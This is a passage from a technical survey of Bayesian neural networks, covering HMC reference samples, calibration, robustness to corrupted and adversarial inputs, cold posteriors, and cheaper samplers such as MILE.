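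A more direct test is to compare the chains' predictions. On CIFAR-10, one chain's average prediction chose the same class as the average of the other two for 94.0% of the test images, but for only 86.0% of corrupted versions of those images. Chains that had each covered the posterior thoroughly would agree almost everywhere. Either each chain has few effective samples for the doubtful images, or the chains cover different sets of functions, but we can't tell which from these figures. Pooling the chains also improved accuracy. A single chain averaged 89.6%, while Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, calculated 90.7% for all three together.

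Izmailov and colleagues conclude that they can find no evidence of poor mixing in the space of predictions. That is too strong for CIFAR-10, where 9% of the probabilities failed even a lenient test. But there is good evidence that the chains moved a long way:

- For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain, so barriers between modes did not confine a chain to a narrow set of functions.
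- Three networks from one chain, 50 iterations apart, appeared to lie in separate modes on a flat slice through weight space. An HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so the researchers infer that these regions connect through other dimensions.
- On a synthetic regression problem with 120 data points, two chains from different random starts gave almost identical predictions, with high uncertainty away from the data.

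In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) later measured the distance between consecutive networks in the released CIFAR-10 samples and found that it averaged 1.37 times the length of the weight vector. Independent draws from a wide distribution centred on zero would give about √2, or 1.41, so a single HMC iteration removed most of the dependence on the previous position. This measure mainly reflects the many weights that the data barely constrain, and it can't detect slow movement in a few important directions.

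None of these tests can rule out that all three chains missed an important region of the posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. The samples only approximate the exact posterior, though they are the best available reference for a network of this kind.

### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

HMC had higher accuracy and test log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB than every other method tested, including the ensemble of 50 networks. It also usually did best on five small regression datasets, where one chain of 90 iterations sampled a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units.

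The original paper shows most of these results only as plots. Balabanov and colleagues calculated exact figures from the published CIFAR chains and trained their own ensembles of 50 networks for comparison.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HMC | 90.7% | 0.307 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 88.8% | 0.339 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100, HMC | 67.4% | 1.205 | 0.131 |
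| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 62.8% | 1.477 | 0.157 |

The ECE results are less favourable to HMC. Izmailov and colleagues found that a single ordinary network had the worst ECE on every dataset and that the other methods were about equally well calibrated. In their table, however, HMC's ECE on CIFAR-10 is twice the ensemble's. HMC tended to be underconfident, whereas the single network was very overconfident.

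So the most faithful posterior available was not the best calibrated. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which requires the right prior.

HMC's advantage comes from averaging networks that are individually poor. Kim and colleagues took ten networks from the HMC samples and ten from a chain of SGHMC, the minibatch sampler with friction, that started from the same point. The individual HMC networks had an average NLL of 0.800, against 0.690 for SGHMC. After their predictions were averaged, HMC had the lower NLL, 0.381 against 0.464, because its networks differed more from one another. On some test images, the probability of the true class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across the HMC networks. A user who could store only one network would be better off with ordinary training.

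The choice of prior had little effect. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a wide range of prior variances gave better results than ordinary training, although a very small variance hurt. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed logistic prior on IMDB changed accuracy from 86.6% to 86.9% and ECE from 0.029 to 0.024. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that which functions are plausible before seeing any data depends more on the architecture than on the distribution of the weights. They tested only simple priors centred on zero, so the results don't show how much a prior based on knowledge of the task might help.

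The gains mean less in practice because the experiments used a reduced training set and no data augmentation. In the final paper, every method used the same 40,960 images. In the draft, the competing methods used all 50,000, and the text describes SGLD and an ensemble of ten networks as on a par with HMC. If that is right, about 22% more data helped as much as HMC's far greater computation. The lack of augmentation matters even more. Kim and colleagues' SGHMC networks had an error rate of 13.3% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 7.1% with it, though the second result also used an artificially sharpened posterior. HMC's 9.3% error rate is therefore good under these restrictions but not for CIFAR-10 in general.

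### Detecting unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether the CIFAR-10 networks were less confident on images from two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The researchers compared HMC and the deep ensemble with two methods designed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. ODIN does this by adjusting the input and the output probabilities, and the Mahalanobis method does it by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

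| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| SVHN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |

The figures are AUROC, so HMC misranked a random SVHN house number and a random CIFAR-10 image about 12% of the time, while the Mahalanobis method did so 0.9% of the time. HMC beat the ensemble by only 2.8 percentage points on SVHN and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, despite using 2,400 times the computation.

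The comparison used the confidence of the averaged prediction as the score, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It doesn't show whether mutual information from the same samples would do better. But the result fits the earlier point that even an exact posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Good sampling also did not protect against corrupted images, on which HMC was less accurate than the deep ensemble.

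### How close did cheaper methods come?

A method that needs less computation than HMC can match its accuracy while making different predictions, so Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions directly, using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If, for one image, HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another method gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the two agree on the class and the total variation is 0.1.

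The first row below compares one HMC chain with the other two, which indicates how precise the reference is. Cyclical SGHMC repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, and mean-field variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 20 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 10,000 per chain | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
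| SGHMC | 10,000 per chain | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 10,000 per chain | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

A single network agrees with HMC 8.5 percentage points less often than the HMC chains agree with one another. Cyclical SGHMC closes 84% of that gap with roughly 1/2,000 of the computation of one HMC chain, and the deep ensemble closes 71% with roughly 1/800. Izmailov and colleagues emphasise the remaining differences and warn against judging true BNNs by their approximations. For someone with a fixed amount of compute, the more useful finding is how much of the gap the first 10,000 or so epochs close.

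Deep ensembles came much closer to HMC than variational inference did, which undermines the habit of classing them as a non-Bayesian alternative. The paper's text also ranks them ahead of SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for CIFAR-10, but its table puts them slightly behind.

The experiment requires so much computation that later researchers have tended to reuse the samples. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) used SGHMC for its own experiments because HMC is extremely compute-intensive. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described full-batch HMC as the gold-standard reference.

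The samples also served as the reference for a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants had to approximate HMC's predictions as closely as possible. The tasks listed by NeurIPS (2021) included medical images and regression as well as CIFAR-10. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports hundreds of submissions. All the winners used approximations that covered several modes, which fits the poor results of variational inference with a single bell curve per weight.

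Such a distribution also ignores correlations between weights. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) looked for them in the released chains, one layer at a time. Weights in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network were mostly uncorrelated. Those in the middle layers had substantial correlations, although the estimates there were less precise.

Balabanov and colleagues came closest to HMC with an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks that used dropout, which switches off random units. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 94.1% agreement with HMC and a total variation of 0.080, about as close as the HMC chains are to one another. However, they chose the dropout rates to match HMC, so the result shows that HMC can be imitated with less compute, but not that anyone could find the imitation without the HMC reference. The ensemble was also underconfident,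 like HMC, with an ECE of 0.057 compared with 0.028 for their ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, agreement was only 77.2%, though the HMC reference is weaker there, with 40 networks per chain.

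## When does a well-sampled posterior still mislead?

Sampling the posterior more accurately helps only if the posterior itself is good, which depends on the prior and the likelihood. Bayes' rule compares candidate networks with one another, so it doesn't show when all of them are wrong. Where the data contain no evidence, the posterior simply matches the prior.

A well-sampled posterior can mislead, first, because of model misspecification, which means that no candidate model matches the process that generated the data. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability, when the true rate is 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The posterior now puts almost all its probability on 80%, which is wrong, and more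 flips only increase that probability. Epistemic uncertainty is close to zero because it measures only the disagreement among candidates. Better sampling can't help, because the posterior in this example is already exact.

The second fault is that the training data don't constrain the weights at all in some directions, so the posterior stays as wide as the prior there. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace the most surprising failure of HMC-sampled networks to this fault.

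### Accuracy on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues found the failure when they tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and pixelation, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. The table shows accuracy averaged over all corruptions and intensities, next to accuracy on clean images.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
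| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC went from joint first to last when the images were corrupted. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. At the highest intensity, HMC's log-likelihood was also slightly worse on average than the ordinary network's, so better uncertainty did not make up for the errors. Cyclical SGHMC, which came closest to HMC's predictions on clean images, was less robust than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that an approximate Bayesian method that does well on corrupted data may be approximating the posterior poorly.

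More samples did not help either. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues raised the number of HMC samples from 10 to 1,200 in the follow-up work on MNIST digits, accuracy on brightened digits went from 23.7% to 23.4%. Accuracy on clean digits was about 98% throughout.

### One dead pixel

In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are black, with value zero, in every training example. Consider a unit in the first layer that computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₂ is such a dead pixel. Training always multiplies w₂ by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, then

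p(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ p(D | w₁) p(w₁) × p(w₂)

and the posterior for w₂ is simply its prior.

Suppose that the data fix w₁ at 2 and that the prior for w₂ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the unit outputs 2 in every sampled network. If some corruption raises x₂ to 3 without changing the digit, the unit receives 2 + 3w₂. It then outputs 0 in a quarter of the sampled networks and more than 5 in about a sixth, and its average output rises to 2.45.

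An ordinary network avoids this problem because training looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The prior for w₂ peaks at zero, so the MAP network has w₂ = 0 and outputs 2 whatever the value of x₂. In practice, weight decay pulls unused weights towards zero, and most networks start with small weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, but that larger starting weights made them less robust to most corruptions.

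In a linear model, the random weights would only increase the uncertainty, because positive and negative values of w₂ cancel and the average of 2 + 3w₂ is still 2. The ReLU prevents this cancellation by cutting off the negative values.

Given the prior, the posterior should be uncertain about the pixel, because the data contain no evidence about it. But the prior is a poor description of what people know about digits, since it makes a pixel in the corner no less likely to matter than one in the centre. The corrupted images are also often easy to recognise, so a model that is nearly always unsure what they show is of little use.

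A constant pixel is easy to delete, but any fixed linear relation among the inputs causes the same problem. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior spread and affects the output once noise makes the pixels unequal. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of an image, so the relations that matter are those within a patch. Shifting an image leaves its patches intact, and convolutional BNNs cope well with shifts, but pixel noise breaks almost every relation.

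Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation directly. Along directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the BNN's sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly their prior spread, while the MAP network's weights were near zero. Noise added only along the 50 least variable directions hurt the BNN much more than the MAP network, whereas noise along the 50 most variable directions hurt both about equally. This is strong evidence for a small network on digits. Applying the explanation to the larger CIFAR-10 network is an extrapolation, though that network showed a similar pattern of failures.

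The mechanism also explains why methods that need less computation are less affected. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of MAP networks. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent a wide spread in the difference between two weights and a narrow spread in their sum at once. But it can represent the spread of a single dead pixel's weight, so it is only partly protected. The table compares three fully connected networks on MNIST.

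| Test images | MAP network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Very small training sets should cause similar trouble, because many relations hold by chance in a few examples and fail in new ones. With 50 training digits, HMC had an accuracy of 53.4% and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%. Raina and Schmah obtained encouraging results with 500 digits, but their BNN used mean-field variational inference with a weakened prior term, so their results may not hold for a well-sampled posterior.

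### Priors designed for the problem

If the prior causes the problem, a better prior should reduce it. The one that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose, EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights a bell curve with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot gets a wide prior, and a dead pixel gets a prior variance of only ε. With ε = 0.0001 in the example above, w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the corrupted pixel adds noise of 0.03 instead of 3. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

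EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was the only BNN variant that consistently matched a deep ensemble of ten networks on log-likelihood and ECE.

The first prior did little to improve accuracy on brightened or foggy digits. Those corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior, SumFilter, pulls that sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits, but not on digits with Gaussian noise.

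Each prior therefore helps with the kind of shift it was designed for, and EmpCov can make performance worse under other kinds. In one test, ten pixels in each training image revealed the correct class, but the test images lacked this information. EmpCov lowered the accuracy of a fully connected BNN from 90.8% to 87.0%, because the misleading pixels varied strongly in training, so it gave them a wide prior. General-purpose priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not solve the problem.

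### Does exact inference detect unfamiliar inputs?

A well-sampled posterior can be too erratic on corrupted inputs and too certain on others. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a simple example of overconfidence. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere, and the data come from the first. A few observations eliminate the second, and epistemic uncertainty then vanishes for all inputs, including those far from any data.

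Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, which might seem to answer the objection. But the prior determines how much weight each function gets, and many flexible priors still favour functions that agree away from the data. To study this without sampling error, Henning and colleagues used networks of infinite width. With a suitably scaled prior, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible. The prior is then summed up by a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance at a new input x is

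k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

The first term is the prior uncertainty and the second is the amount that the observation removes.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), depends only on the distance between inputs. With an observation at x₁ = 1, the posterior variance is 0 at x = 1, 0.63 at x = 2 and almost 1 at x = 4. Uncertainty is therefore high far from the data, as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires.

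By contrast, a ReLU network with one input and no bias terms can only compute a straight line through the origin for positive inputs. One exact observation at 1 fixes the slope, which leaves no uncertainty in the prediction at 100. In the formula, the kernel for positive inputs is proportional to x × x′, so the two terms cancel at every positive x.

Biases and additional inputs make the effect less extreme. Even so, D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that the kernels of ordinary ReLU networks do not measure distance. When they sampled finite-width networks with HMC on a two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty had much the same shape as in the infinite-width case, so poor sampling is unlikely to explain it.

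The earlier HMC results from Izmailov and colleagues, on synthetic regression and CIFAR-10, show that a BNN can be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They are consistent with the theoretical point that exact inference doesn't guarantee this extra uncertainty.

Another response is to choose a network whose kernel depends on distance. D'Angelo and Henning show that units with a cosine activation, or units that respond to the distance from a centre, give a kernel close to the RBF kernel. They demonstrate this only in low dimensions, and expect the link between uncertainty and data density to weaken as the input dimension grows. Other researchers build the desired behaviour into the prior over functions, but their methods require specifying in advance which region of inputs to cover, and nobody knows this for OOD inputs.

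High uncertainty away from the training data can also conflict with good prediction. In one experiment where the true function was periodic, a prior restricted to periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior, though both estimates were noisy. The periodic prior also gave low uncertainty far outside the training range, which was justified because its assumption was correct. A model with strong prior knowledge can predict accurately on inputs unlike any in its training data. If that prior knowledge is wrong, the model's uncertainty will not reveal the error.

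How much this matters for images is less clear. D'Angelo and Henning found that an infinitely wide network trained on digits was much more certain about one picture of clothing than about one of the digits. But they had picked the clothing image it was most certain about and the digit it was least certain about, so the example shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

### Do cold posteriors mean the model is wrong?

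If the prior and likelihood were right, tampering with the posterior should not improve predictions. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and others reported that it did. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is a temperature and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A cold posterior, with T below 1, puts more probability on the best settings. If two settings have posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, then at T = 0.1 the odds between them change from 2 to 1 to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. As Izmailov and colleagues recount, the study found that BNNs at T = 1 predicted worse than a single trained network, both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for IMDB film reviews, and that cooling brought large improvements.

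Inaccurate sampling probably accounts for part of this. The study used minibatch samplers, whose errors tend to spread the samples too widely, and cooling would counteract that. Its IMDB results at T = 1 were good with larger minibatches. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same IMDB network with HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried, although slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE.

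On CIFAR-10, data augmentation was the decisive factor. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalising the signals inside the network.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Per batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Yes | Per image | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
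| No | Per batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | Per image | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, plausibly because the likelihood counts each photograph once, although its flipped and shifted copies carry extra information. If the copies were worth five independent photographs, the likelihood should count five times, as it does at T = 0.2 (which also sharpens the prior). This would explain why, in the table, augmentation raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point at T = 1 but by 6 to 9 points at T = 0.1.

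Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. This removes the concern about the posterior for unaugmented data, but it is less reassuring for practitioners, who normally use augmentation. The best result in the table combines augmentation with a cold posterior.

A second explanation is that the usual likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If each chooses that label with probability p, the probability that all three do is p³. A likelihood that uses p instead of p³ overstates the noise, so the posterior gives too much weight to networks that fit the labels badly. Cubing the likelihood would correct this and is equivalent to cooling it to T = 1/3.

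Sommer and Rügamer, who argue in favour of sampling, cite studies from 2021 and 2022 to attribute much of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood together. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* gives some support, since a prior that favours confident predictions nearly matched a cold posterior. But cooling to T = 0.1 made predictions worse on unaugmented CIFAR-10, so overstated label noise can't justify that much cooling there. The table doesn't rule out a benefit from milder cooling.

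Wenzel and colleagues themselves suspected that the Gaussian prior was at fault. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for ordinary test images, because HMC did well at T = 1 with a wide range of prior variances and with other simple priors. The evidence is stronger for corrupted images, as the dead pixel shows. Cooling can help there too, since it pulls unused weights towards zero. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as robust to Gaussian noise on MNIST as an ordinary network. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that T = 0.01 reduced accuracy on brightened and striped digits and improved it little on average across all the corruptions.

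### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Many attacks use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss most. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that, under idealised conditions, this gradient averages to zero over the posterior.

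1. Real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs.
2. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every network in the posterior fits perfectly everywhere on that surface. The loss is therefore constant along it, and any remaining gradient points straight off the surface.
3. For almost every point and every such network, there is another that makes the same predictions on the surface but has the opposite gradient at that point.
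4. A prior that doesn't distinguish between the two networks gives them equal weight, so their gradients cancel.

The dead pixel illustrates both the idea and its weakness. At x₂ = 0, the gradient of the unit's output with respect to x₂ is w₂, which averages to zero over the posterior, so the average gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. But a zero gradient at one point doesn't make the prediction safe some distance away. At x₂ = 3, the average output has moved from 2 to 2.45, and a quarter of the networks output 0.

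Carbone and colleagues also expected considerable protection outside the idealised limit, and their experiments seemed to confirm it. A BNN sampled with HMC kept 97% accuracy on MNIST digits under a strong iterative attack. A later paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), extended the claim to attacks that don't use gradients.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind these results and found errors that had weakened the attacks, including numerical problems that set many gradients to zero. After the errors were corrected, the attacks reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with the reported 97%. The paper does not dispute the theorem.

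They also trained their own BNNs. On MNIST, the strong attack reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6% for an HMC-sampled network and to 1.1% for an ordinary network. Three approximate methods did no better, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell from about 94% to about 5%. These attackers knew everything about the model and could sample from its posterior. This is the standard test for robustness claims, but many real attackers know less.

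A BNN that misclassifies attacked inputs could still be useful in a referral system if it were uncertain about them. Feng and colleagues tested this with sets of MNIST images, half of them altered. They referred the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over referral rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random referral 50%, and a detector that refers the unaltered images first 12.5%. The altered images were digits changed to cause confident errors in the first test, and pictures of clothing changed to make the model more certain in the second.

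| Method | Attacked digits | Disguised clothing |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5% | 15.5% |

For the approximate methods, the uncertainty detected attacks worse than chance, because the system referred mostly genuine digits and answered the altered images. HMC did clearly better, and its uncertainty still weakly distinguished attacked digits from genuine ones. But on a dataset of clothing images, its score for attacked inputs was 41.3%, also worse than chance. A better posterior therefore makes the uncertainty more robust to attack, but not enough to rely on. Feng and colleagues also found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty alone over total uncertainty.

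### What a user can check

Accuracy and calibration on ordinary test data can't reveal the dead-pixel problem, because the weights involved have no effect on such data. Users have to test on inputs changed in ways they might encounter in deployment, such as images from another camera or hospital, or copies with added noise and different brightness. An ordinary network and a small deep ensemble are worth running on the same inputs for comparison. Without knowing that a single trained network reached 69% on pixelated images, a user might attribute the HMC network's 44% to the difficulty of the task.

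Users can check new inputs without labels by finding the directions in which the training inputs hardly vary and measuring how far the new inputs shift along them. A large shift is a reason to distrust a BNN with a standard prior, whatever its predicted uncertainty.

No collection of test sets can cover every OOD input a model might meet. D'Angelo and Henning suggest instead generating inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. If many do not, low uncertainty is not evidence that an input is familiar. They demonstrated this on simple low-dimensional data, and generating such inputs for large images would be harder.

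Posterior predictive checks can expose a bad likelihood. A check draws a network from the posterior, uses it to simulate new labels for the training inputs, and compares them with the real labels. If 8% of the simulated labels differ from the network's most probable class but only 2% of the real labels do, the model assumes more label noise than the data contain. This mismatch is one of the suspected causes of the cold-posterior effect. Because the check uses the training inputs, it too can't detect faults that appear only on other inputs.

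To test claims of adversarial robustness, Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the size of the permitted input changes until the model fails. If it never fails, the attack is probably faulty. The attack should also target the uncertainty estimate if the system uses it to decide which inputs to refer.

Recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions can correct the predicted probabilities, but methods such as temperature scaling leave the ranking of the classes unchanged. If the HMC network were recalibrated on the most heavily pixelated images, its average confidence would fall to about 44%, and a system that answers only when confidence is above 95% would refer most of them. Referring them would avoid serious errors, but it wouldn't recover the correct answers that an ordinary network would have given.

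## How far have warm starts, minibatches and parallel chains cut the cost?

HMC needed about 61 million epochs to sample one CIFAR-10 network, and it spent almost all of them moving slowly through weight space using gradients from the full training set. Recent methods reduce this computation by using ordinary training to find plausible regions, sampling only near them, and running many short chains in parallel. Some of their developers now argue that sampling takes about as long as training. For small networks, this is roughly true of running time but probably not of the number of operations, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed for predictions.

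### Bayesian deep ensembles

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues proposed the basic recipe, the Bayesian deep ensemble, in 2024:

1. Train K networks in the ordinary way from different random starts.
2. Start one MCMC chain from each trained network (a warm start) and discard a short warm-up.
3. Pool the samples from all the chains and average their predictions.

The first step replaces the search for a plausible region, which chains with random starts often fail to find. On at least two of the four datasets tested with three layers of 32 ReLUs, no chain with a random start beat linear regression. A likely reason is that many ReLUs in a random network output zero for every training example. Small changes to their weights then leave the likelihood unchanged, so its gradient with respect to those weights is zero and can't guide the chain to a better fit. In a later test with warm starts and 1,000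 samples, the pooled models beat linear regression on all six datasets, and the warm-up fell from 10,000 steps to 100.

Short chains also avoid the slow crossing between modes, because each explores only the area around its starting point. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, but since the chains exchange no data, K chains on K processors take about as long as one chain on one processor.

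The recipe no longer weights the modes correctly. Every chain contributes the same number of samples, so a mode's weight is the share of training runs that end there rather than its posterior probability. In the earlier example, this error changed a pneumonia probability from 0.84 to 0.60. The pooled set is best understood as a deep ensemble with a group of similar networks in place of each member.

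In tests on six small regression datasets, using networks with two layers of 16 ReLUs, the pooled samples had a higher test log-likelihood than the plain ensemble in all six, although on one dataset (energy) the gain was smaller than the variation between data splits. Short runs could be unstable. On a dataset about concrete, the error with 100 samples varied greatly between splits and averaged 0.70, compared with 0.32 for the plain ensemble. With 1,000 samples, the average fell to 0.31.

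### Sampling at constant speed

The chains in that study used NUTS, which still took far longer than training the networks. In their follow-up, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues replaced NUTS with microcanonical Langevin dynamics and kept the rest of the method. They call the combination microcanonical Langevin ensembles (MILE).

In HMC, the simulated puck speeds up as it slides downhill. In microcanonical dynamics it always moves at speed 1, and the gradient can only turn it. If u is the direction of travel and d the number of weights, the motion follows

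dw = u dt

du = sideways part of [ ∇ln(p(D | w) p(w)) dt / (d − 1) + η dW ]

where dW is random noise, η is its strength, and the sideways part is the part at right angles to u. The gradient turns the puck towards more plausible weights, while the noise keeps it from following the same path for ever. The name comes from physics, where a microcanonical system has a constant total energy. Here the definition of energy ensures that the time spent in each region matches its posterior probability. Random turns leave the energy unchanged, so the method doesn't need friction to balance them.

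A computer simulates this motion in finite steps, which make the energy drift. MILE measures how much the energy error varies per weight and adjusts the step size to keep that variation near a target. It doesn't reject steps where the energy drifts, so some bias remains.

The warm-up is much longer than 100 steps because a trained network is not a typical draw from the posterior. A Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about 100 units away, where there is far more volume. U is about 5,000 higher there. A chain that starts at a peak has to move outwards before its samples are representative.

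MILE therefore runs each chain for a fixed 60,000 steps: 50,000 for warm-up and tuning, and 10,000 for sampling, from which it keeps 100 or 1,000 networks. Each step takes two full-data gradients, so a chain takes 120,000 gradients. NUTS often ran close to its limit of 1,024 gradients per iteration. At that limit, 1,100 iterations take about 1.1 million gradients, roughly nine times as many as a MILE chain. Because MILE chains all run the same number of steps, parallel chains finish together, whereas a parallel NUTS run lasts until its slowest chain finishes.

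The energy target falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during warm-up, so each chain explores coarsely at first and finely later. This resembles cyclical stochastic-gradient MCMC, which Ruqi Zhang and others introduced in 2020. In that method, a single chain repeatedly takes large steps to leave one mode and then small steps to sample the next. MILE runs one such cycle in each of many parallel chains.

The table shows results for networks with two layers of 16 ReLUs. The sampling times come on top of the training time.

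| Dataset | Training the ensemble (min) | Sampling, NUTS (min) | Sampling, MILE (min) | Log-likelihood, ensemble | Log-likelihood, NUTS | Log-likelihood, MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 |
| Bike sharing | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 |
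| Protein | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 |

MILE was eight to nine times as fast as NUTS on the two largest datasets, but only 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast on three others, and slightly slower on the smallest. It had the best log-likelihood on all six. The gains over a plain ensemble were smaller for image and text networks. For a network with 61,706 weights trained on clothing images, MILE raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.5% and log-likelihood from −0.227 to −0.216. For one small text network trained on film reviews, it did not improve on the ensemble.

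### Minibatches and uneven noise

MILE computes every gradient on the full training set, so it takes more computation as the dataset grows. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a minibatch version called SMILE. Microcanonical dynamics needs random changes of direction, and SMILE gets them from the errors in minibatch gradients instead of adding noise.

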